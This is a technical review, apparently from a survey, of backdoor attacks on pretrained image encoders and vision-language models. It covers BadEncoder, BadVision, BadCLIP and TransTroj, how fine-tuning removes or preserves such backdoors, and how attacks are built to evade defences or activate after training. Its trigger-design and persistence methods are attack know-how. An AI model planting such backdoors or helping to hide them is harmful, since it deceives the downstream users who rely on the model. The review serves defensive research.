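The result doesn't seem to depend on one encoder or team. *BadEncoder* also attacked an encoder that Google had pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and reached an ASR between 98.93% and 99.99% with the same type of head. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 99.48% for BadEncoder with a ResNet-18 encoder on SVHN before applying any defence.

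However, all the trained heads in *BadEncoder* have two hidden layers, and many CLIP users train a linear head. On STL10 with the small ResNet-18 encoder, the ASR stayed between 93.96% and 99.96% when the size of the hidden layers and the way the head was trained were changed. A linear head would therefore probably inherit the backdoor too, since hidden layers can amplify small differences between embeddings and a linear layer has less room to do so. But the linear head must still classify the reference input correctly, preferably by a wide margin, and it may fail to do so on a difficult task.

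The zero-shot rows are the closest evidence of how a trained linear head would behave, because the zero-shot classifier is also linear and the bound above applies to it. But a head trained on the user's images may have different decision boundaries, which may be why some of Carlini and Terzis's backdoors failed against a linear head. This difference should matter less for BadEncoder, which makes the encoder represent triggered images much like a real picture of the target class, though the zero-shot results can't confirm that.

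### When the reference input fails

The attacker needs the user's head to classify the reference input correctly but cannot check this in advance. To test how much this matters, *BadEncoder* tried three different truck photos from the web, again with the ResNet-18 encoder and the two-hidden-layer head for STL10.

| Reference input | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | 76.18% | 99.73% |
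| Second truck | 76.10% | 11.64% |
| Third truck | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The head misclassified the second and third trucks, and the attack failed with both. About 10% of the test images are trucks, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. The score of 0.23% means that the trigger stopped the head from recognising almost all of the real trucks. Most likely, the backdoor worked as designed, and the triggered images took on the embedding of the reference input and the wrong class that went with it. The attacker missed the target class, but the classifier would still be wrong about most images with the trigger.

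By the same reasoning, a classifier that sorts photos of fish, with no truck class, would probably assign every triggered image to whichever species its head assigns to a truck. This remains a prediction, because *BadEncoder* measured only clean accuracy on tasks that the attack hadn't targeted.

Using all three photos at once restored the ASR to 99.24%. The paper concludes that one correctly classified reference input is enough. One set of three truck photos is limited evidence for that, but adding photos takes the attacker almost no effort, so users shouldn't expect an attacker's unlucky choice of reference input to protect them.

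### Tests against three defences

*BadEncoder* also tested three defences that existed at the time. All of these tests used small encoders pretrained on CIFAR10, not CLIP.

Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion on the finished classifier. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign images to that class, and checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small pattern. It reports a backdoor if its anomaly index exceeds 2. The backdoored classifiers scored 1.940 on the traffic signs, 1.340 on the house numbers and 1.251 on STL10, so it missed all three, the first narrowly. One possible reason is that the white square covers about a tenth of these small images, so the smallest pattern for the target class may not stand out.

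MNTD trains a detector on many clean and backdoored models. Detectors trained on 200 of each classified ten clean and ten backdoored STL10 classifiers with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. According to the paper, this may be because BadEncoder does not alter how the downstream classifier is trained. A version of MNTD adapted to encoders, with backdoored training examples made by BadEncoder, averaged 52%. That test covered only six encoders, which is too few to conclude much, and the paper notes that more training examples might have helped.

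PatchGuard instead limits how much a small region of the image can influence the classifier's decision. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a certain size would change a correct answer. The share of test images with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, was 0% on all three tasks. PatchGuard did lower the ASR, from 98.64% to 56.34% on the traffic signs, from 99.14% to 59.89% on the house numbers and from 99.73% to 46.46% on STL10. It was the only one of the three defences that made any difference, but about half of the attacks still succeeded, so a user would hardly want to depend on it.

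These tests are about five years old. Newer detectors examine the encoder itself, and attacks such as DRUPE now make triggered embeddings harder to tell apart from clean ones.

### Backdoored encoders inside larger models

Like some image classifiers, large vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them in free text, often contain a frozen encoder. In the usual design, as *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes it, a frozen image encoder extracts features, a trained adapter converts them into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA-1.5 uses a large version of CLIP's image encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, a bigger encoder from another family.

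Liu and Zhang's BadVision attacks such encoders. It aims for the whole content of one target image, including the scene and background, rather than just a class, as BadEncoder does. This is harder because vision-language models use the encoder's more detailed internal features, which can run to over 40,000 numbers, while a classifier typically uses an embedding of a few hundred.

Two of BadVision's loss terms serve much the same purpose as $L_0$ and $L_2$, but its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image rather than a visible square. The attack first searches for a pattern that already moves the clean encoder's output towards the target, then changes the weights, which therefore need less adjustment. A further loss term trains the encoder to ignore other, similar patterns, mainly to avoid detection.

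Liu and Zhang count the attack as successful if the model's caption mentions the main content of the target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. On photos from five datasets, BadVision succeeded 100% of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4. In LLaVA's encoder, the average cosine similarity between triggered images and the target rose from about 0.29 to 0.85. Features with a similarity of 0.85, scaled to length 1, would still be about 0.55 apart, much further than the 0.2 in the linear-head example, but the language model described the target anyway. *BackdoorIDS* reports a similar attack success rate of 99% for BadVision in LLaVA-1.5.

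A backdoored vision-language model can give a detailed, coherent account of a scene that isn't there and keep answering questions about it, whereas a backdoored classifier can only choose a wrong label from the user's list. With the *Mona Lisa* as the target image, LLaVA described a photo of an airliner as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum. In a driving example, the photo showed cars waiting at a red light and the target image showed an open road lined with trees. In separate answers about the triggered photo, the model said that the car could keep its speed and that it could turn left immediately. The attacker didn't have to write these answers or anticipate the questions.

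The table shows how this affects the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and F1 combines precision and recall on questions about whether an object is present.

| Benchmark | Clean encoder | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2 questions (accuracy) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |
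| GQA questions (accuracy) | 62.3% | 61.7% | 34.4% |
| POPE, random objects (F1) | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 |

The roughly 35% accuracy on the two sets of questions overstates how well the model did, because more than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, on which it scored little better than chance. It got only 14.73% of the open-ended questions right. Without the trigger, captions became slightly worse, and the other scores hardly changed.

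Since the backdoor is in the encoder, it doesn't depend on one language model. Liu and Zhang used the same encoder in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA without any further backdoor training, and the ASR was again 100%. A variant of the attack has no target image and instead pushes the features of triggered images away from their normal values. It reduced LLaVA's scores on captioning and question answering almost to zero.

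However, an attack that works against a classifier may fail in a larger model. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to this setting, its success rate was 99% to 100% with EVA in MiniGPT-4 but averaged only 2.2% with CLIP in LLaVA. It also ruined the CLIP encoder. LLaVA's score for COCO captions fell from 91.2 to 3.5 even without the trigger, which any user would have noticed. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP's encoder is too small to learn this backdoor and keep working normally. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and researchers often spend less effort tuning a rival method than their own. They acknowledge that the changes images undergo as they spread online may destroy the faint trigger.

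A clean encoder doesn't make the rest of a vision-language model safe. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) targets the adapter, which in LLaVA-1.5 has about 21 million weights, far less than 1% as many as the language model. In *Under the Skin* (2026), the backdoor is in the language model and responds to a text trigger. The attacker works backwards through the untouched encoder to find an image whose features resemble that trigger.

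The backdoor can even be in the code that comes with a model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, add a few lines that check the input for a particular piece of text and, if it is present, add a fixed vector to the model's internal features. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. They apply this to several families of models, including CLIP. Retraining the weights would leave the code in place, although it might change what the added vector does.

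## What full fine-tuning does to a backdoor

A frozen encoder passes on its backdoor because the user never changes the weights that contain it. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and it has removed some backdoors after a single pass through the user's data, even though none of the user's images contained the trigger. But fine-tuning isn't designed to remove backdoors, so it does so less reliably than a repair method that is. Whether it succeeds depends on the learning rate, which layers the user trains and how the attacker built the backdoor.

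### How clean data can weaken a trigger it never shows

In full fine-tuning, the user trains all the weights to reduce the loss on clean images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the loss does not directly depend on how the model responds to it. But the same weights process clean and triggered images, so adjusting them to fit the clean ones also changes the scores of the triggered ones.

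The trigger's margin $m(\theta)$ is the target class's score on a triggered image minus the highest score of any other class. The backdoor works on that image as long as the margin is positive. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L$, which changes the margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\,\nabla m \cdot \nabla L$$

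The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the changes that reduce the clean loss also reduce the margin.

Suppose the margin starts at 4 and the inner product stays at 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step lowers the margin by 0.002, so the backdoor stops working after about 2,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, it takes about 200,000 steps. If the user's dataset fills 100 batches, the higher rate requires about 20 passes through the data and the lower rate about 2,000, which hardly anyone would run.

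The inner product can also be zero, in which case clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged, or negative, in which case clean training strengthens it. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on CLIP-like models, claims to prove that clean fine-tuning moves the weights in a similar direction to training the backdoor, which would make the product negative.

Freezing the encoder removes its weights from the sum and leaves only the head's. With BadEncoder, the head's contribution tends to help the attacker. Triggered images have nearly the same embedding as the reference input, an image of a truck, so as the head learns to recognise trucks, it also raises the truck score of triggered images.

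The formula is an approximation for small steps and becomes unreliable at high learning rates. The inner product also changes during training, because the clean gradient shrinks as the loss falls and both gradients change as the weights move. Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each weight, and weight decay shrinks weights regardless of the data. Some encoders also contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of their inputs that can change during training without any gradient.

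### BadEncoder after one pass through the data

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, tested full fine-tuning against the BadEncoder attack, using its official code. They backdoored a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained without labels on CIFAR10 and built a classifier for STL10 on it. When they trained only the head, a small multilayer network, the attack success rate was 99.8%. When they trained the whole model instead, it fell to 12.7% after one pass through the training data, which took about 14 seconds on a GPU.

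The remaining 12.7% probably means the backdoor has little effect left, because a trigger with no effect scores about 10% on STL10. Sha and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR10 and STL10, used CIFAR10, STL10 and SVHN as downstream tasks, and report that full fine-tuning always removed the backdoor almost immediately.

This was much faster than in the made-up example. STL10 has 5,000 labelled training images, so one epoch is only about 20 steps at the pretraining batch size of 256. At Sha and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0003, removing a margin of 4 with an inner product of 2 would take nearly 7,000 steps. Either the real product was far larger, or the optimiser moved the weights much further than plain gradient descent would.

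Their learning rate was the same as in pretraining, which is high for fine-tuning an encoder like CLIP. The CLIP experiments described below use rates between 0.000001 and 0.00005, which are 6 to 300 times lower. Learning rates are not strictly comparable between networks and optimisers, but with a gap this large, one epoch may not be enough for CLIP.

### A backdoor that failed before fine-tuning

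In one pairing in this experiment, the attack failed even when Sha and colleagues trained only the head. They measured an ASR of 0.2% for an encoder pretrained on STL10 and applied to CIFAR10. *BadEncoder* reports 98.51% for the same pairing and 12.30% for a clean encoder. Sha and colleagues conclude that the attack is unstable across datasets, but they don't explain the 0.2% result.

A score this far below 10% resembles the result for the third truck photo in *BadEncoder*, where the trigger worked but sent images to the wrong class. The most likely explanation is that Sha and colleagues' head also misclassified the reference input.

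Counting the wrong class in the evaluation would also give an ASR near zero. Sha and colleagues also trained the head for 200 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0003, whereas *BadEncoder* used 500 epochs at 0.0001, and a different head can assign the reference input to a different class. If the encoder's batch-normalisation layers kept updating while its weights were frozen, that could weaken a backdoor, though it wouldn't by itself explain why the ASR was so far below 10%.

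Whatever the reason, this pairing is not evidence that full fine-tuning removes a backdoor, because the attack had already missed its target. It also shows why a low ASR after fine-tuning needs checking, since the trigger may still be causing errors. In the CIFAR10-to-STL10 experiment, the ASR ended close to the natural rate instead of near zero, which is much more consistent with a trigger that had lost its effect.

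### Learning rates and supervised classifiers

Sha and colleagues also tested complete classifiers trained with labels and backdoored through poisoned training images. These were much harder to clean, particularly when the user kept the original task. The table compares ordinary full fine-tuning with a method they call super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate. The BadNets trigger is a visible patch, while the Blended trigger is hard to see.

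| Model and use | Attack | ASR before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new task (STL10) | BadEncoder | 99.8% | 12.7% after 1 epoch | n/a |
| Classifier trained on CIFAR100, new task (CIFAR10) | BadNets | 94.5% | 22.1% after 100 epochs | 9.6% within 3 epochs |
| Classifier trained on CIFAR10, same task | Blended | 99.8% | 97.8% after 100 epochs | 8.1% |

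In the second row, the user replaces the output layer, so the attacker's original target class no longer exists. The ASR in that row measures whether the trigger still makes the model assign images to one particular class.

The gradient formula may explain why the third row is so different. A classifier that already fits its training data has a small clean loss and small gradients, so more training on a clean version of that data barely changes the weights. A new task starts with a high loss and therefore large gradients. Sha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the attacks in the three rows also differ.

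They did vary the learning rate for classifiers kept on their original task. At 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, it fell gradually over that period, and at 0.1 the backdoor disappeared within one epoch. The formula predicts this order, although 0.1 is far outside the range where a first-order approximation is reliable. The higher rates also reduced clean accuracy.

Super-fine-tuning cycles the learning rate between high values, meant to make the model forget the trigger, and low values, meant to recover accuracy on clean images. For the first ten epochs, each cycle climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back. After that, the rate cycles only up to 0.001. On a CIFAR10 classifier with the Blended backdoor, clean accuracy after super-fine-tuning was 93.7%.

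The method needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 20% of the CIFAR10 training set, it reduced the ASR of Blended to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work with 10% of the data in almost all cases, but it also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

### How easily the backdoor comes back

A low ASR doesn't mean the weights have returned to what they would have been without the attack. Sha and colleagues took a CIFAR10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, whose ASR they had reduced from 95.4% to 7.3%, and trained it again on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned with the same trigger. The ASR was back at 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean classifier needed seven to reach a similar level.

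With 1% poisoned data, the clean classifier took 15 epochs to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.9%, while classifiers that had been through various defences passed that level in three to six epochs. Traces of the backdoor probably remain in the weights and make it easier to relearn. Classifiers treated with super-fine-tuning relearned it less easily than those treated with some other methods. With 0.1% poisoned data, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% for super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that tries to isolate poisoned images and break their link to the target label.

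This experiment makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows the earlier attack and can retrain the cleaned model. The more realistic danger for a downstream user is probably a later update with new training data that the attacker has poisoned. These experiments used small supervised classifiers on their original task, so they don't show how quickly a BadEncoder backdoor would return in an encoder after full fine-tuning.

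### Which layers have to change

Many methods between frozen use and full fine-tuning train only part of the network. The Latent Backdoor attack shows how much it can matter which layers are retrained. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the attack in *Regula Sub-rosa* for users who download a complete classifier, replace its output layer and retrain only the last few layers.

Suppose an attacker wants a company's future face-recognition system to mistake other people for one employee. The attacker takes a public face classifier, temporarily adds the employee as a class and chooses an internal layer $K$. They then look for a small square pattern that makes other people's photos resemble the employee's at that layer. Next, they adjust the weights to strengthen the effect, using the loss

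$$J(\theta) = \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K}(x \oplus b),\ \phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for classifying image $x$ as its true class $y$. In the second, $F_\theta^K(x \oplus b)$ is the output of layer $K$ for an image with trigger $b$, $\phi$ is the typical output for the employee's photos, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this term. Finally, the attacker restores the old output layer. The published model has no class for the employee, so a scan of its classes finds nothing. The backdoor starts working when the company adds that class.

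If the user freezes the first $K$ layers, the later layers inherit the backdoor for the same reason that a head inherits BadEncoder's. Yao and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer face classifier, retrained to recognise 65 new people. The ASR was 100% when the backdoor was at layer 14 and the first 14 layers were frozen. Clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% when the user started from the clean model. The ASR was also 100% on traffic signs and irises, and 96.6% on handwritten digits.

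They then left the backdoor at layer 14 and varied how many layers the user froze. The ASR dropped to 0% when training included any layer before the fourteenth. The backdoor survived intact when the user trained the last two layers, but was lost when the user trained the last four. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites the later conference version of the paper and gives the drop as 99% to 0% when the user trains all layers.

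For this attack, training more layers helps only if they include the ones that produce the backdoor. The user doesn't know which layers those are, and the attacker can influence which layers the user trains by publishing instructions on which to freeze. Such advice wouldn't look suspicious. Yao and colleagues point out that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer.

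An attacker would prefer to put the backdoor as early in the network as possible. Yao and colleagues couldn't move it much earlier, because the first layers output so many numbers (25,000 in the face classifier) that their optimisation often failed. They expect an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

Training one extra layer of a CLIP encoder may not be enough to remove a backdoor. BadEncoder adjusts the final embedding, so every encoder layer could contribute to its backdoor, and retraining only the last one might leave most of those contributions intact. Sha and colleagues compared training only the head with training the whole model, but did not test anything in between.

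### Measurements on CLIP

Direct evidence on full fine-tuning of backdoored CLIP encoders is scarce. Jin and colleagues provide some by comparing several older attacks with their own, which is designed to become active through fine-tuning. With a ResNet-50 fully fine-tuned on RESISC, a set of satellite images in 45 classes, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.25% to 22.40% for FAB and from 97.81% to 7.46% for NeuBA. NeuBA has no target class and its ASR counts any wrong answer, so much of the remaining 7.46% may have been ordinary error.

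On a CLIP B/16 encoder already fine-tuned on ImageNet, the drop for FAB was even larger, at 97.9 percentage points. Jin and colleagues found CLIP harder to backdoor than the ResNet-50 and suggest that its representations shift more during clean fine-tuning. But these results for rival methods come from a paper proposing a new one, and Latent Backdoor didn't work properly in this comparison even before fine-tuning. Its ASR on the ResNet-50 was 1.27% before and 2.26% after, about what guessing among 45 classes would give.

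Their results also show that ASR can hide the loss of a backdoor. On a two-class task using microscope images of lymph nodes, with "no tumour" as the target, Latent Backdoor had an ASR of 57.02% on the ResNet-50 after full fine-tuning. The flip rate was only 1.89%, so the trigger caused almost none of these apparent successes.

There is better evidence on how far CLIP moves at different learning rates. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on OpenAI's B/32 model. The 80 runs covered two tasks, four learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005 and five random seeds. After each run, Xia measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects and animals unrelated to the training. The table gives averages over all rates and seeds.

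| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 60.22% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images), full fine-tuning | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT, LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds), full fine-tuning | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets, LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% |

LoRA's average on Pets is low largely because it hardly learned the task at the lowest learning rate, where it scored 19.13%. At its best rate, it scored 91.91%, slightly above full fine-tuning's best result of 91.20%. It also retained 51.91% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.01% for full fine-tuning.

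Full fine-tuning therefore changes CLIP substantially even at learning rates far below those in Sha and colleagues' tests. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning removes a backdoor, but doesn't show that it does, because Xia's encoders had no backdoor. If training rotated all the image embeddings together, they would no longer match the text embeddings, and zero-shot accuracy could collapse. Triggered images would still be as close to images of the target class as before, so a new head would inherit the backdoor.

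LoRA preserves CLIP better than full fine-tuning does, so it may also preserve more of a backdoor in a tampered encoder. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning removes more of a backdoor from language models than LoRA does. The paper argues that the usual explanation, that LoRA's small matrices can express only a limited range of changes, doesn't fully account for the difference. Until someone runs the same comparison on backdoored CLIP encoders at matched learning rates, it seems safer to assume that LoRA gives less protection than full fine-tuning.

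### The costs of changing every weight

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet in seconds, but that time is a poor guide to CLIP, which is much larger and uses larger images. A shortage of labelled data may be a bigger obstacle. In Yao and colleagues' face experiment, accuracy fell as the user trained more layers on the same photos, because the network began to overfit. People often download a pretrained model because they have little data, which also makes them the most likely to lose accuracy by using this defence.

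A fully fine-tuned encoder can also do worse on images that differ from the training data, such as photos from another country or camera. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) studied this on ten benchmarks, with encoders including CLIP. A new head usually starts with random weights, so the first gradients adjust the encoder to suit an untrained head. This can damage features that the encoder uses for other images but not for the user's own. Training the head first and then the whole network gave better accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

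*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) uses another approach, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. With CLIP, this raised accuracy on shifted data by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, without reducing accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy on shifted data was 1 to 9 points higher than the original zero-shot model's.

Training the head first and WiSE-FT both protect what the encoder learned in pretraining, which could include a backdoor. Training the head first lowers the clean loss before the encoder's weights change, so the encoder gets smaller gradients. WiSE-FT averages the original and fine-tuned weights, which directly restores part of the attacker's weights. Suppose the trigger's margin was 4 in the original model and −1 after fine-tuning. If the margin changed linearly between the two sets of weights, an equal average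 would have a margin of 1.5, and the trigger would work again. Real networks aren't linear, so the margin could be higher or lower.

A language-model experiment gives some support to this worry. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), full fine-tuning on new tasks reduced a backdoor's ASR to 67% and hurt accuracy on the original task. Freezing some parameters largely preserved that accuracy but left the backdoor at full strength. Mixing clean examples of the original task into the new training data restored much of the accuracy and brought the ASR back to 100%.

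## Backdoors built to survive fine-tuning or to be activated by it

Full fine-tuning mostly removes backdoors whose designers hadn't planned for it. An attacker who does plan for it can build either a persistent backdoor, which works at release and keeps working after the user's clean training, or a dormant one, which has little or no effect at release and is activated by that training. Testing the downloaded encoder may reveal a persistent backdoor, but a dormant one may not be detectable until the user has trained the classifier.

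### Triggers that already resemble the target

BadEncoder's white square has nothing in common with a truck. The attack has to create the link between them entirely by changing the weights, and none of the user's clean images reinforce it. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, started from a better trigger. Their target was "banana", and before touching the weights they searched for a small patch that already moved images towards bananas in the clean CLIP model. In simplified notation, the loss for the patch is

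$$L = L_t + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\ d^{+} - \lambda_2 d^{-} + \mu\big)$$

$L_t$ gets smaller as patched images move closer to captions about bananas. $d^{+}$ is the distance from the patched images to real photos of bananas, and $d^{-}$ is the distance from the patched images to ordinary photos of other things. If $\lambda_2$ is 1, the second part reaches zero once the patched images are closer to the banana photos than to the other photos by the margin $\mu$. Liang and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of which paired a patched image with a banana caption.

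Because the patch starts out close to the target, the weights need to change less, so later training has less to undo. Clean training also keeps photos of bananas near banana captions, which helps keep any other image that shares their features near those captions too.

The table compares BadCLIP with three older attacks on the same encoder. The first three result columns give the zero-shot attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet. CleanCLIP is a repair method that adds a loss on altered copies of the images and captions. For the last column, Liang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear head on 50,000 ImageNet images.

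| Attack | At release | After clean contrastive training | After CleanCLIP | Frozen use, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% | 0.18% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% | 0.05% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 99.14% |

Both parts of the trigger loss contribute. With only the caption term, the ASR after CleanCLIP was 74.47%. With only the photo terms it was 65.24%, and with both it was 87.56%. (A more careful choice of which images to poison accounts for the remaining two points.)

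The clean training in this experiment continues CLIP's own contrastive training on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, with no head and no new task, so it is not full fine-tuning in the usual sense. The 92.50% figure is therefore good evidence about a user who continues pretraining, but much weaker evidence about one who trains a classifier for satellite images.

The last column matters more for frozen use. Three backdoors that work on more than 96% of images in zero-shot use almost always fail when a linear head is used instead, as did some of Carlini and Terzis's. BadCLIP still works with a linear head, presumably because it makes the encoder embed triggered images close to real photos of bananas. Its exact success rate is uncertain, since a rerun in *BadCLIP++* gives 76.00% instead of 99.14%, but none of the 11 older attacks in that rerun exceeds 1.38%.

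One of the 11 is BadEncoder, which scored 88.97% in zero-shot use and 1.38% with the linear head. The low score is little reassurance to users, because the head may have misclassified the reference input, which is easy with 1,000 classes. It does show that a linear head won't always inherit the BadEncoder backdoor.

### A tighter cluster and more stable weights

BadCLIP++ appeared in February 2026 as an extended version of BadCLIP. Its trigger looks like a small QR code placed at random positions, and its poisoned captions are the original captions with a phrase about the target inserted. In the search for the trigger, one new term pulls the embeddings of all triggered images into a tight cluster, and another moves the cluster's centre towards the average embedding of real banana photos. When the attacker trains the weights, a further term keeps triggered images close to their poisoned captions,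 and a penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for normal performance.

With the same encoder and the same number of poisoned pairs, BadCLIP++ had a zero-shot attack success rate (ASR) of 99.99% both before and after clean contrastive training, and 99.98% after CleanCLIP. CleanerCLIP, a later repair method, lowered it only to 96.32%. The same method cut BadCLIP's ASR from 98.81% to 1.61%, although BadCLIP had been hard to remove with the repairs its designers tested. Through a linear head on the frozen encoder, BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% on ImageNet but only 47.80% on CIFAR10, so even this backdoor is much less effective on some tasks.

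The paper's proof that clean training won't weaken the backdoor depends on a condition:

$$\|\bar v_{\text{target}} - \bar v_{\text{other}}\| > \kappa\,\varepsilon$$

The left side is the distance between the average embedding of clean target images and that of other clean images. $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed distance between the centre of the triggered cluster and the target average. $\kappa$ measures how unevenly changes to the weights move the embedding in different directions, where 1 is perfectly even. If the averages are 0.8 apart and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the condition holds when $\kappa$ is below 8.

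In a large network, $\kappa$ could be much higher than that. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only small steps near the attacker's solution. It also assumes that the user trains with CLIP's contrastive loss, so it doesn't apply to a user who adds a new head and trains with a classification loss.

### Surviving a new task

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested full fine-tuning with a new head in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*. Their attack, TransTroj, adds an optimised trigger to BadEncoder's approach. The attacker downloads about ten pictures of the target class and averages their embeddings. The attacker then looks for a faint pattern over the whole image that moves other images' embeddings towards that average in the clean encoder, and changes the weights only after finding it.

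In these experiments, the user added a linear head and trained the whole network for 20 epochs. After this training, TransTroj's ASR ranged from 91.47% to 100% across three image-only encoders and six tasks. The table gives some of the results after full fine-tuning for two encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

| Encoder and task | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 9.81% | 13.74% | 100% |
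| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 5.75% | 7.71% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, Pets | 81.28% | 4.47% | 99.73% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR10 | 0.09% | 81.95% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16, traffic signs | 0.25% | 67.91% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16, Pets | 0.11% | 64.98% | 100% |

Sha and colleagues found that full fine-tuning always removed BadEncoder, but here it kept an ASR of 81.28% on Pets with the ResNet-18. This may be partly because the learning rate for this encoder was a third of theirs. ImageNet also contains many dog breeds, so the encoder may have needed to change less for this task.

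BadEncoder's 0.09% for the transformer on CIFAR10 is far below the natural rate of about 10%, so the trigger probably survived fine-tuning but sent images to a class other than the attacker's target.

Wang and colleagues argue that TransTroj survives fine-tuning because the trigger's resemblance to the target doesn't depend on the backdoor, so fine-tuning doesn't affect it. This slightly overstates the case, since fine-tuning can change which features an encoder relies on. But a user whose task includes the target class has to keep the encoder good at recognising that class, which tends to preserve the features the trigger imitates. The attack success rate fell substantially when Wang and colleagues made the trigger much fainter, which fits this account.

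They call the attack task-agnostic, meaning that the attacker doesn't need to know the user's dataset, though that dataset does have to contain the target class. A single "sunflower" backdoor in the ResNet-18 worked on all three datasets that include sunflowers, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98.68%. One encoder could also carry five triggers for five different tasks, each with an ASR above 98%.

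Two simple repairs reduced accuracy without fully removing the backdoor. Wang and colleagues reset the last few convolutional layers of the ResNet-18 to random values before fine-tuning it on Pets. Resetting four layers lowered the ASR to 32.92% but also cut accuracy from 88.33% to 79.49%, and resetting fewer left the ASR high. Disabling half of the channels that respond least to clean images reduced accuracy to 76.73% and left the ASR at 89.59%. Wang and colleagues also attacked CLIP's image encoder, but they compared their attack with others only on the image-only encoders.

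### NeuBA, an attack without a target class

For the NeuBA attack, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, trained encoders to give every image with a particular trigger the same preset vector, without choosing a target class. The attacker can't know in advance which class the user's head will assign to that vector, but can find out by sending the finished system an image that contains only the trigger. The encoder learns six triggers with six widely separated vectors to make it likely that at least one trigger leads to the class the attacker wants.

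Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attacked VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16. They then trained the encoder and head together on three two-class tasks, such as cats against dogs, and the ASR was 100% for every class. But these are the best results from five runs, and six vectors can cover two classes much more easily than 45 classes. The researchers acknowledge that the attack is hard to apply when a task has more classes than there are triggers.

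In the original NeuBA experiments, the link between trigger and vector was already in place at release, and the user trained every layer. This fits poorly with Jin and colleagues' account, which groups NeuBA with attacks that fine-tuning activates and says it assumes a partly frozen encoder. NeuBA relies on fine-tuning changing the weights only slightly and on the user's data containing nothing like the trigger. The weights may change that little at low learning rates, but NeuBA lost most of its effect when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on RESISC.

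### Backdoors that wait for the user's training

Hibernated Backdoor and FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor) are earlier attempts at a dormant backdoor. As Jin and colleagues describe it, Hibernated Backdoor trains the encoder so that the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor point in similar directions, so each step the user takes to learn the task also strengthens the backdoor. FAB, which comes from work on language models, simulates the user's fine-tuning during the attack and adjusts the weights so that the backdoor appears when fine-tuning ends. Jin and colleagues say both methods assume that the user's task is similar to the pretraining task.

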